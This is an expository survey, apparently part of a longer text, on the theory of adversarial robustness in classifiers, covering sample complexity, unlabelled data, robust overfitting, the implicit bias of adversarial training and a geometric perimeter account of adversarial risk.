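With $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=5$ and every entry of $\mu$ equal to 1 or $-1$, each coordinate of an input has the right sign only 58% of the time. Yet one training example is enough to produce an accurate linear classifier. With weights $w=yx$, the score margin on a new example has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the error rate is about 0.004%. The noise in the weights is independent of the noise in the new example, so their products mostly cancel in the sum.

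An adversary can make the noise in the weights add up instead. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, a tenth of the noise in each input, it lowers the score margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1\approx20{,}350$ and makes almost every answer wrong. With the ideal weights $w=\mu$, it would lower the average margin only from 10,000 to 5,000. The margin's standard deviation would be 500, so an almost perfectly robust classifier exists. Using the average of $y_ix_i$ over five examples as the weights gives a robust accuracy of about 57%, and using ten examples gives 99.6%.

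With $n$ examples, the noise in each averaged weight has size $\sigma/\sqrt n$. While this noise dominates, $\|w\|_1$ is about $0.8\,d\sigma/\sqrt n$, and the margin stays positive if $n$ exceeds roughly $0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma^2$ grows as $\sqrt d$, the number of examples needed grows as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

No other algorithm can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues prove that with fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every algorithm has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$. For the proof, they draw $\mu$ from a standard normal distribution. Given the training sample, $\mu$ is then normally distributed around some estimate $m$. New examples have mean $m$ if their label is $+1$ and $-m$ if it is $-1$, with the same covariance. If no entry of $m$ is larger than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the adversary can subtract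 $m$ from the positive examples and add it to the negative ones. This gives the two classes identical distributions, so any classifier is wrong half the time. The entries of $m$ have variance $n/(\sigma^2+n)$, and the largest of $d$ such entries is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ standard deviations from zero, which leads to the logarithm in the bound.

The same shift works against every classifier trained on the sample, so adversarial examples transfer in this model too. But the lower bound is vacuous unless the dimension is very high. In the example with 10,000 inputs and one training example, the largest entry of $m$ is typically about 0.8, which an adversary limited to 0.5 can't cancel.

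The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the type of data. In a second model, each coordinate of an input is 1 or $-1$ and matches the pattern of the input's class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate back to 1 or $-1$ undoes any $\ell_\infty$ perturbation smaller than 1, and one example is enough to make it robust. On MNIST, the network of Mądry and colleagues had learnt such a threshold by itself, and building one in greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10, building one in made no significant difference.

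### Unlabelled examples

Stability around an input doesn't depend on its label, so the extra data needed for robustness may not have to be labelled. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved this for the Gaussian model using self-training. Their method fits a classifier to the few labelled examples, uses it to label the unlabelled ones, and averages the newly labelled inputs, each multiplied by its assigned label. Wrong labels weaken the signal by a constant factor, while the noise still averages out. In the example above, a classifier trained on one labelled example gets 99.996% of the labels right, so ten unlabelled examples are practically as good as ten labelled ones. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) independently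 reached similar conclusions for Gaussian data.

Carmon and colleagues then added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and used TRADES for the final training. Accuracy under the strongest attack they tried rose from 55.4% with TRADES alone to 62.5%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they removed the labels from 531,000 extra training images. Robust accuracy still rose by 4–10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point. The extra images had to be relevant, however. In the Gaussian model, if only a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled examples contains any signal, the number of relevant examples needed grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$.

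### Why correct extra data can raise clean error

A shortage of training data may also explain part of the loss in clean accuracy. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) found in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the training set grows. The weak-feature model of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't predict this, because its trade-off persists with unlimited data.

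Their explanation applies even when a perfectly accurate and robust model exists and every perturbed example has the correct target. In an adaptation of their three-dimensional example, let the true weights be $(1,0,-1)$ and the only training example be $x=(0,0,1)$ with target $-1$. Many weight vectors fit it, and the one with the smallest Euclidean norm is $(0,0,-1)$. If we add the perturbed copy $(0.1,0.1,1.1)$, whose true target is also $-1$, the smallest weight vector that fits both is $(0.5,0.5,-1)$.

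The first weight has moved closer to its true value, but the second has moved away. If the inputs are uncorrelated with mean squares of 1, 10 and 1, the clean squared error rises from 1 to

$$0.5^2\times1+0.5^2\times10=2.75.$$

The minimum-norm rule penalises all weights equally, but an error in the second weight adds ten times as much to the clean error. If all inputs had the same mean square and were uncorrelated, adding correct data could never raise this estimator's clean error. The increase also disappears once the training data and their perturbed copies span the whole input space.

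Unlabelled inputs help because they show which errors in the weights raise the clean error most. Robust self-training considers only weights that satisfy the constraints from the labelled and perturbed examples, and picks those whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. In the example, this gives $(10/11,\,1/11,\,-1)$ and a clean error of only 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the method never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model, and its robust error equals its clean error.

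On CIFAR-10, adding robust self-training to PGD training raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary network still had higher clean accuracy, at 95.2%, so the theorem's guarantee did not fully hold in this experiment.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test data for as long as training continues. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed that adversarially trained networks can instead become less robust on test data. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, reducing the learning rate after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Robust test accuracy reached 56.8% just after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

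They found the same pattern, which they named robust overfitting, on all four data sets they tried (CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes):

| Data and attack | Best robust test accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
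| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

This decline is separate from catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of single-step training. Smoother learning rate schedules didn't prevent the decline, and none matched the best accuracy of the abrupt schedule. Larger networks were more robust at their best, but they also lost robustness with further training.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means using the version of the network that had the highest robust accuracy on held-out images during training. With 1,000 images held out, a smaller network reached a robust test accuracy of 53.1%, almost the same as the 53.3% it reached when the stopping point was chosen using the test set itself. Rice and colleagues compared early stopping with other remedies, each at its best setting, including cutout, which hides a random patch of each image, and mixup, which trains on weighted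 averages of pairs of images and their labels.

| Remedy, CIFAR-10 | Best robust test accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 unlabelled images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Only the unlabelled images clearly improved on early stopping, and only when combined with it, because accuracy fluctuated widely late in training. At the best point in training, they added about 6.5 points, roughly half the 12.7-point gain that Raghunathan and colleagues reported over the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues. The networks differ in size, but part of the larger gain is probably due to the baseline having trained for too long.

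The same problem affected comparisons between training methods. The 56.6% robust accuracy reported for TRADES, which made it look like a large improvement on PGD training, came from a network saved before the decline. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same architecture and number of attack steps as in the TRADES evaluation. They conclude that early stopping alone matches the gains of nearly all the newer algorithms of the time.

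### Worst-case losses and algorithmic stability

Algorithmic stability offers one explanation of why longer training hurts. The argument compares two training runs on samples of $n$ examples that differ in a single example, with the examples in the same order. If the loss is convex and smooth in the parameters, a small gradient step on a shared example never moves the parameters of the two runs further apart. They can move apart only at steps on the replaced example, which make up $1/n$ of the steps on average.

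The gradient of the worst-case loss can jump even when the ordinary loss is smooth, because a small change in the weights can abruptly change which perturbation is worst. For the model $wx$ with input 1 and target 1, the squared loss $(1-w)^2$ has slope $-2$ at $w=0$. If the input can be perturbed by up to $\varepsilon=0.1$, the worst-case loss is $(|1-w|+0.1|w|)^2$, which has slope $-2.2$ just below zero and $-1.8$ just above it. Two training runs with weights just either side of zero therefore end up about 0.04 apart after one gradient step with learning rate 0.1.

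In general, the worst perturbations for two sets of parameters can be up to $2\varepsilon$ apart. Let $A$ limit how fast the loss changes with the parameters, and let $B$ limit how fast its parameter gradient changes with the input. Each step with learning rate $\eta$ can then add up to $2\eta B\varepsilon$ to the distance between the runs, even on a shared example. After $T$ steps, the expected gap between the adversarial risk and the robust training loss is at most

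$$2A\,\eta T\Big(B\varepsilon+\frac{A}{n}\Big).$$

In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025) prove this bound for decentralised training, in which several computers hold separate data and repeatedly average their parameters with their neighbours'. They credit the single-computer version to Xiao and colleagues (2022). The ordinary $A/n$ term shrinks with more data, but the $B\varepsilon$ term doesn't depend on $n$.

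The bound also gives a reason for early stopping. The optimisation error falls roughly as $1/(\eta T)$, while the bound on the gap grows with $\eta T$. If we ignore constants and the remaining error from noisy steps, the best value of $\eta T$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon+1/n}$, so the best amount of training decreases as the radius grows.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the prediction using logistic regression on ten computers with ten examples each. The gap grew with the radius and the number of steps. It was smaller when all the computers were connected than when they were isolated, which the bound doesn't capture.

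This is weak evidence about neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. A growing upper bound also doesn't prove that the gap itself grows. The extra term is pessimistic even for linear classifiers. Their worst Euclidean perturbation depends only on the direction of the weights, so two training runs with nearly the same weights, well away from zero, have nearly the same worst perturbation. If the term described real networks well, extra images would help less than they do in the experiments with unlabelled data.

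Alternatively, the training task itself may become harder. The perturbations change with the network, so late in training it learns from different images than it did earlier. If the later perturbations depend more on details of individual training images, what the network learns from them may carry over less well to perturbed test images. One can separate this effect from ordinary overfitting by saving the perturbed images at several stages and training a new network on each set. If the gap between training and test accuracy is larger for later sets, the data have become harder to learn from.

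### The price of fitting noise

Robust overfitting has also renewed interest in interpolation, or fitting the training data exactly. For squared loss and noisy targets, *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives a short argument that close fitting leaves a gap between robust training loss and adversarial risk. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise, which no model can predict, and let $\hat R$ be the clean training loss. If the model has Lipschitz constant $L$, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ increases the size of a residual by at most $L\varepsilon$, so the robust training loss is at most $(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\varepsilon)^2$. The adversarial risk is at least $\sigma^2$. With $\sigma^2=0.25$, $\hat R=0.04$ and $L\varepsilon=0.1$, the gap is therefore at least $0.25-0.09=0.16$. But the same formula gives 0.21 with no adversary ($\varepsilon=0$), so this gap is ordinary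 overfitting rather than an effect specific to robustness.

In regression, interpolation itself does harm robustness when perturbed test inputs can reach training inputs. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, consider inputs spread over a $d$-dimensional cube and targets equal to a smooth function plus noise. On clean inputs, an interpolating model can learn as fast as any other, because it can follow a good smooth estimate almost everywhere and have a narrow spike at each training point, where a new input almost never lands.

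An adversary can move the input onto the spike at any training point within reach. If the true function is constant, the squared error is then at least the largest squared noise among those points. Suppose the inputs are uniform on a unit square, the noise has variance 1 and the adversary can change each coordinate by 0.05. With 1,000 training examples, about ten are within reach of a typical input, and the largest squared noise among them is typically about 3.4. With 100,000 examples, about 1,000 are within reach, and it rises to about 11.5. Peng and Yang call this increase the curse of sample size.

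They prove that an extra term of this kind affects every interpolating method, whatever its algorithm. Without the requirement to interpolate, the best possible worst-case rate for a function of smoothness $\beta$ is of order

$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)},$$

where $r$ is the radius. A model that fits the data only loosely can still achieve this rate, provided it leaves residuals large enough to avoid following the extreme noise.

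*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) extends this to very wide networks whose training is close to regression with a fixed kernel. With ordinary training and early stopping, such networks achieve the optimal rate for adversarial risk without training on perturbed examples. If training continues until the network interpolates, the adversarial risk diverges. For a kernel with narrow spikes, interpolation is harmless on clean inputs, but the adversarial risk becomes infinite after a finite training time.

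For linear regression, the weight norm measures the damage. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables, the true weights are $w^*$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. A residual then has standard deviation $s=\sqrt{\sigma^2+\|w-w^*\|_2^2}$. A Euclidean attack lengthens it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, so the adversarial risk is

$$s^2+2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon\,s\,\|w\|_2+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2.$$

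With $\sigma=1$, a weight vector of length 1.8 at distance 0.4 from the true weights has a clean risk of 1.16, and one of length 1 at distance 0.5 has a clean risk of 1.25. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, their adversarial risks are 3.52 and 2.39, so the shorter vector has the lower adversarial risk despite its slightly higher clean risk.

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) derives limiting formulas for the risk of adversarially trained linear models with Gaussian data, and Hassani and Javanmard (2024) do the same for two-layer networks. According to Peng and Yang's summary of these results, models with more parameters than examples achieve the lowest clean risk, but not the lowest adversarial risk when the attack is strong. Peng and Yang add that the estimators in these studies don't interpolate, but Ribeiro and colleagues showed that adversarially trained linear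 regression does fit its training data exactly when the perturbation radius is small enough.

### When a perfect fit does no harm

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove an apparently opposite result in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to weight each one. In their data model, one patch contains a signal vector of length $\|\mu\|_2$ that determines the label, and the others contain only noise perpendicular to the signals. They train a simplified two-layer transformer on perturbed examples until its robust training loss is nearly zero.

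The result requires a dimension much larger than the number of examples $N$. It also requires $N\rho^2$ to be large enough, where $\rho$ is the length of the signal divided by the typical length of the noise in a patch. If the adversary can move each patch by at most $\tau$, which must be below a constant times $\|\mu\|_2$, then for some constant $C$

$$\text{clean error}\le e^{-Cd\rho^2},\qquad \text{robust error}\le e^{-Cd\rho^2(1-\tau/\|\mu\|_2)^2}.$$

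For example, if $Cd\rho^2=20$ and $\tau$ is half the signal length, the bound on robust error is $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, while the bound on clean error is about $2\times10^{-9}$. When $\tau$ is small, the attention learns to favour the signal patch. When $\tau$ is larger, the perturbations cancel what the attention would otherwise learn, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still be robust, but it needs more examples or a stronger signal.

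This doesn't contradict the results on regression, because the assumptions differ. In the transformer model, every training label is correct and only the inputs are noisy, so a perfect fit doesn't force the model to learn any wrong answers. In the regression models, the targets are noisy, so an exact fit is wrong at every training point.

The distance between test and training inputs also matters. When the dimension is fixed and the sample grows, an adversary can reach more and more training points. In the transformer model, the noise patches of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so an adversary limited to perturbations smaller than $\|\mu\|_2$ can't turn a test input into a training input unless the signal is longer than the noise. Interpolation therefore harms robustness when the model fits wrong targets and those targets affect its predictions on inputs that an adversary can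 reach from test inputs.

CIFAR-10 doesn't clearly meet the distance condition. Images from different classes are far apart compared with the usual perturbation radius, so an attack is unlikely to move a test image onto a training image with another label. A wrong label could still affect a network's predictions over a larger region, as in Nakkiran's example of memorised label errors.

Bartoldson and colleagues suspect that some perturbed images no longer fit their original labels. If so, adversarial training also creates wrong labels, and a network that fits all its perturbed training images learns some wrong answers even though the original labels were correct.

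## Which separating line gradient descent chooses, from 2019

Many classifiers can fit the same training data perfectly, and some are more robust than others. With logistic loss, training on separable data never reaches a minimum, and the direction the weights approach depends on the training algorithm. Researchers call an algorithm's tendency to favour some perfect fits over others its implicit bias.

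Soudry and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that ordinary gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the boundary. Convergence is very slow. The error typically falls as $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps.

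### Reaching a large margin sooner

In *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Charles, Rajput and colleagues (2019) asked how many steps training takes to reach a given margin. Ordinary gradient descent may need exponentially many. The same is true of a method that adds adversarial examples to the training set and then picks any classifier that separates all the points collected so far. This method can be that slow because a high-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are far apart, and an unlucky sequence of classifiers can go through them one by one while the margin stays small.

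Gradient training on fresh adversarial examples needs only polynomially many steps. Charles and colleagues first show this for a variant of the Perceptron, an algorithm that changes its weights only after a mistake. Suppose all inputs have length at most 1 and all labels are $+1$ (flipping the sign of an input and its label together changes nothing). Let $u$ be the unit vector with the largest margin $\gamma$, and let the adversary make Euclidean perturbations of size $\varepsilon<\gamma$. Whenever a perturbed example $x-\varepsilon w/\|w\|_2$ has a score of zero or less, the algorithm adds that example to its weight vector $w$.

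Each correction increases $w\cdot u$ by at least $\gamma-\varepsilon$, so after $T$ corrections $\|w\|_2\ge T(\gamma-\varepsilon)$. But the added example has a non-positive score and a length of at most $1+\varepsilon$, so each correction increases $\|w\|_2^2$ by at most $(1+\varepsilon)^2$. Together these give

$$T(\gamma-\varepsilon)\le(1+\varepsilon)\sqrt T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad T\le\Big(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\gamma-\varepsilon}\Big)^2.$$

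With $\gamma=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the algorithm stops after at most 121 corrections, and every training example is then more than 0.1 from the boundary. The bound on corrections grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches $\gamma$, so the argument guarantees a large margin but not the largest possible one.

For logistic regression, Charles and colleagues prove that the robust training loss falls roughly as $1/t$. A misclassified point has a loss of at least $\ln 2$, so once the average robust loss over the $n$ training points is below $(\ln 2)/n$, no allowed perturbation can cause an error on any of them, and the margin exceeds $\varepsilon$.

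### The direction of largest robust margin

Li, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, identified the direction that adversarial training approaches. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, it is the unit vector with the largest robust margin,

$$u_\varepsilon=\operatorname*{argmax}_{\|w\|_2=1}\;\min_i\;\big(y_i\,w\cdot x_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big),$$

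provided that some linear classifier gets every perturbed training example right. Geometrically, each training example becomes a box, and the chosen boundary is as far as possible from the nearest box. The attack determines the shape of the boxes, but the distance to them is Euclidean because gradient descent takes Euclidean steps. If the perturbations are Euclidean too, the subtracted term is $\varepsilon$ for every unit vector, so adversarial training approaches the same direction as ordinary training.

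*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives an example where the two directions differ. It has two training points, $(1/2,1/4)$ and $(1/2,1/2)$, both with label $+1$, an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $1/4$, and a classifier with no offset.

| Direction | Ordinary margin | Robust margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, $(2,1)/\sqrt5$ | 0.559 | 0.224 |
| Adversarial training, $(1,0)$ | 0.5 | 0.25 |

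The first point, $(1/2,\,1/4)$, determines the limiting weight direction in both ordinary and adversarial training. Ordinary training approaches the direction of the point. Under attack, the adversary can subtract $\varepsilon$ from each feature, so for radii up to $1/4$ the robust direction is proportional to $(1/2-\varepsilon,\,1/4-\varepsilon)$ and turns gradually as the radius grows. At $\varepsilon=1/4$ the adversary can reduce the point's second feature to zero, and that feature gets no weight in the limit.

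According to Feng and Paudice, the proof by Li and colleagues requires a step size no larger than $e^{-\sqrt d}$, up to a constant in the exponent, where $d$ is the input dimension. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if that constant is 1, the limit is $e^{-28}$, or about $7\times10^{-13}$, far smaller than any step size used in practice.

### Any constant step size

Feng and Paudice removed this restriction by proving that, for any constant step size $\eta$, the weights approach the direction $u_\varepsilon$ with an error of order $\ln\ln t/\ln t$. The earlier proof gave an error of order $1/\sqrt{\ln t}$, which falls more slowly.

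They split the weights into a part along $u_\varepsilon$, of length $v_t$, and a perpendicular part $r_t$. Let $\gamma_\varepsilon$ be the largest robust margin. At every step, at least one example has a worst-case score margin of at most $\gamma_\varepsilon v_t$, so its loss still has a slope of at least $\tfrac12e^{-\gamma_\varepsilon v_t}$ in size. Its gradient pushes the weights along $u_\varepsilon$, and hence

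$$v_{t+1}-v_t\ge\frac{\eta\gamma_\varepsilon}{2}\,e^{-\gamma_\varepsilon v_t}.$$

It follows that $e^{\gamma_\varepsilon v_t}$ grows by at least $\eta\gamma_\varepsilon^2/2$ per step, so $v_t$ grows at least as fast as $(\ln t)/\gamma_\varepsilon$, up to a constant. The harder part of the proof compares the actual weights with a reference path and shows that $\|r_t\|_2$ grows no faster than $\ln\ln t$. The error in direction is at most $2\|r_t\|_2/v_t$.

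The two-point example shows that this rate can't be improved in general. After the first step both weights are positive, so the adversary always moves the points to $(1/4,0)$ and $(1/4,1/4)$. Both points increase the first weight, but only the second point increases the second weight, and its loss shrinks faster than the first point's. Up to bounded terms, the first weight is $4\ln t$ and the second is $4\ln\ln t$, and the error is close to the second weight divided by the first.

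That ratio is 0.19 after a million steps and still 0.12 after $10^{12}$. But the slow convergence reduces robustness only slightly here, because at a ratio of 0.19 the robust margin is already 0.246, compared with the best possible 0.25.

Ordinary gradient descent on the two perturbed points would be just as slow. The double logarithm comes from an unusual arrangement of the points, in which the second point has the same margin as the first but does not help determine the direction.

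### A hard data set for every time budget

The result on direction also implies that, on any fixed data set, the adversarial loss falls at a rate close to $1/t$, ignoring logarithms. Yet Feng and Paudice prove that no step size guarantees a low loss on every data set within a given number of steps. For any $\ell_\infty$ radius $\varepsilon$ below 2 and any number of steps $T>64/\varepsilon$, they construct a data set on which the loss after $T$ steps exceeds a positive constant that depends only on $\varepsilon$, whatever the step size.

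Their data set is a single example with label $+1$,

$$x=(2,\,1/q,\,\dots,\,1/q),\qquad q=4T^2,$$

with $q^2=16T^4$ small features. The adversary can more than cancel each small feature, so the best weight on it is zero. But gradient descent keeps stepping over zero. When such a weight is positive, the adversary pushes the feature down and the next step makes the weight negative. The adversary then switches sides and the weight jumps back.

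Each of these weights lowers the robust score margin only slightly, but together they lower it by more than the large feature raises it. A smaller step size shrinks the jumps but also slows the growth of the useful weight, and no step size solves both problems within $T$ steps.

The general constant in the proof is only about 0.005 for $\varepsilon=1$, but the same calculation gives a much larger lower bound on the loss when the budget $T$ is long. With $T=10{,}000$, the loss starts at $\ln2\approx0.69$ and is still at least 0.66 at the end.

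This is consistent with a rate near $1/t$ on every fixed data set because the constant in front of $1/t$ depends on the data and has no upper limit. Suppose the loss on data set $K$ were $\min(1,K/t)$. It would fall as $1/t$ for every $K$, but for any training budget $T$, the loss on data set $T$ would still be 1 at $t=T$. Likewise, the loss on the single-example data set goes to zero if training continues far beyond $T$.

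Even then, it rises again infinitely often. By contrast, according to Feng and Paudice, Wu and colleagues showed in 2024 that the loss in ordinary logistic regression eventually decreases at every step, and that a step size proportional to $T$ can reduce it to order $1/T^2$.

The theorem rules out a guarantee for all data sets, but it implies little about typical ones. With $T=100$, the hard example already has 1.6 billion features. It also depends on the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which puts a kink in the loss wherever a weight changes sign. Charles and colleagues avoid this problem by using the Euclidean norm, whose only kink is at $w=0$.

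### The whole training curve in high dimensions

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, calculates the course of training as well as its limit. The analysis covers linear and logistic regression, among other models, with Euclidean perturbations and inputs from one or two Gaussian classes. Stochastic gradient descent uses each random example once. As the dimension $d$ grows, the random fluctuations average out, and the adversarial risk after $k$ steps approaches a deterministic function of $k/d$, given by a system of differential equations. Simulations of linear and logistic regression moved closer to this curve as $d$ increased.

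For linear regression with one Gaussian class, this explains how the adversary changes the dynamics. Let $s$ be the root-mean-square residual on clean data. The adversarial risk is then $s^2+2\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\varepsilon s\|w\|_2+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$, as in the previous section, and its gradient is

$$\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\frac{\varepsilon\|w\|_2}{s}\Big)\nabla(s^2)\;+\;2\Big(\varepsilon^2+\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\frac{\varepsilon s}{\|w\|_2}\Big)w.$$

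The first bracket multiplies the learning rate of ordinary least squares, and the second is the coefficient of a ridge penalty. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\|w\|_2=1$, reducing $s$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the first from 1.40 to 4.99 and lowers the second from 0.65 to 0.29. Sabelli proves that the risk under stochastic gradient descent evolves like that of a ridge regression whose learning rate and penalty adapt in this way, up to constants that don't depend on the dimension. If the ratio $\|w\|_2/s$ converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression with the limiting coefficient.

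Sabelli also shows that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the minimiser of the adversarial risk, although a constant rate can do so in ordinary least squares without noise. At the solution of the ordinary problem, every residual is zero, so no example moves the weights. With an adversary, every example still has a residual of $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$ at that solution, and random examples keep pushing the weights in different directions.

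### Beyond linear models

The next simplest case is a deep linear network, which multiplies several weight matrices with no nonlinear units between them. Lv and Zhu (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that on separable data the direction of the product of these matrices approaches the maximum-margin direction of the original data. For Euclidean perturbations, this agrees with the single-layer result. They generalise their result to nonlinear homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the score by a fixed power of that constant.

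Most of this theory assumes very small step sizes. It also describes the limit that training approaches if it continues indefinitely. Early stopping, the standard remedy for robust overfitting, ends training well before that limit.

For networks with practical step sizes, the evidence is mainly experimental. Feng and Paudice measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the training loss with respect to the parameters, with the current adversarial examples held fixed. If the loss is quadratic with curvature $h$, a gradient step with step size $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta h$, so training becomes unstable when $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$. In ordinary training on the full data set, sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays near it, which is called the edge of stability. In adversarial training, sharpness also rose at first, but then oscillated while trending down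 to well below $2/\eta$.

This pattern appeared in four architectures, with both single-step and PGD attacks. Replacing the adversarial perturbations with small random ones left the ordinary pattern almost unchanged, so changing the training images at every step isn't enough to produce the effect. But the experiments were small. The main ones used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, squared loss, full-batch gradient descent and $\ell_\infty$ radii of at most 4/255. They don't show whether sharpness also falls in the usual setting, with cross-entropy loss, random batches and a radius of 8/255.

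A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, suggests one possible cause. Its loss depends only on $|ab|$ and is smallest when $ab=0$. Without an adversary, every point with $a=0$ or $b=0$ is a minimum, and gradient descent from a suitable starting point ends near $a=0$, with a large $b$ and sharpness close to $2/\eta$.

If an adversary can change $a$ by up to $\varepsilon$, only the points with $b=0$ remain minima, and the sharpness there is $(|a|+\varepsilon)^2$. Feng and Paudice prove that if the step size is small enough, training ends with $|a|$ at most of order $\sqrt\eta$, except on a few paths. With $\eta=0.01$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a final $a$ of 0.1, the sharpness would be 0.04, while the edge-of-stability level is 200. The adversary removes the sharp minima that ordinary training would have reached. It is unknown whether this also happens in a network, and Feng and Paudice leave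 the general mechanism to future work.

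## Shorter decision boundaries: the geometric account, from 2021

The decision boundary that gradient descent approaches depends on the model, the loss and the step size. In 2021, researchers began to set these aside and study which classifier would have the lowest adversarial risk if the data distribution were known and the input space could be divided in any way. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, showed that adversarial training then amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on the length of the decision boundary.

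### The perimeter formula

Let $A$ be the region where a classifier predicts $+1$, and $A^c$ the rest of the input space, where it predicts $-1$. Let $\rho_+(S)$ be the probability that an example has label $+1$ and lies in a region $S$, and $\rho_-(S)$ the corresponding probability for label $-1$. The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the ordinary risk is $\rho_-(A)+\rho_+(A^c)$.

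If an adversary can move each input by less than $\varepsilon$, an example with label $-1$ fails when it lies in $A$ or less than $\varepsilon$ away from it. The same holds for label $+1$ and $A^c$. Subtracting the ordinary risk leaves two strips, one on each side of the boundary:

$$\text{adversarial risk}=\text{ordinary risk}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A),$$

$$\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)=\frac1\varepsilon\Big[\rho_-\{x\notin A:\mathrm{dist}(x,A)<\varepsilon\}+\rho_+\{x\in A:\mathrm{dist}(x,A^c)<\varepsilon\}\Big].$$

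This is exact for every radius and every way of measuring distance. The strips contain the same examples that Zhang and colleagues count as boundary error. The new step is to treat the probability of the strips as a length. If the classes have continuous densities, a thin strip has a probability of about $\varepsilon$ times the density summed along the boundary. For small $\varepsilon$, $\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)$ is therefore close to the length of the boundary (its surface area in higher dimensions), weighted by the combined density of the two classes, so parts of the boundary where that density is zero add nothing.

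### When a narrow class disappears

Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is $+1$ on an interval of width $a$ in the middle and $-1$ elsewhere, with no noise. A classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no ordinary errors, but a perturbation of up to $\varepsilon$ can push any input within $\varepsilon$ of either end of the interval across the boundary, so its adversarial risk is $4\varepsilon$ (for $a\ge2\varepsilon$). A classifier that always outputs $-1$ has an adversarial risk of $a$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the constant classifier therefore has the lower adversarial risk whenever the interval is narrower than 0.4.

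The erasure need not be complete. If $a=0.3$, the classifier can output $+1$ on the middle 0.1, which no example with label $-1$ can reach. This lowers the ordinary risk from 0.3 to 0.2, but the adversarial risk stays at 0.3 because the adversary can push every example with label $+1$ out of such a narrow region.

The interval's density matters as well as its width. If the interval is four times as dense as its surroundings, the best classifier extends the $+1$ region by 0.1 at each end, and still labels the interval $+1$ down to a width of 0.1. If the interval is sparser than its surroundings, the best classifier shrinks the $+1$ region by 0.1 at each end. In an interval of width 0.5, only the middle 0.1 is then safe from attack, which is 20% of the class, while every $-1$ example is safe. Minimising the average adversarial risk can therefore leave nearly all the adversarial errors in the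 rarer class.

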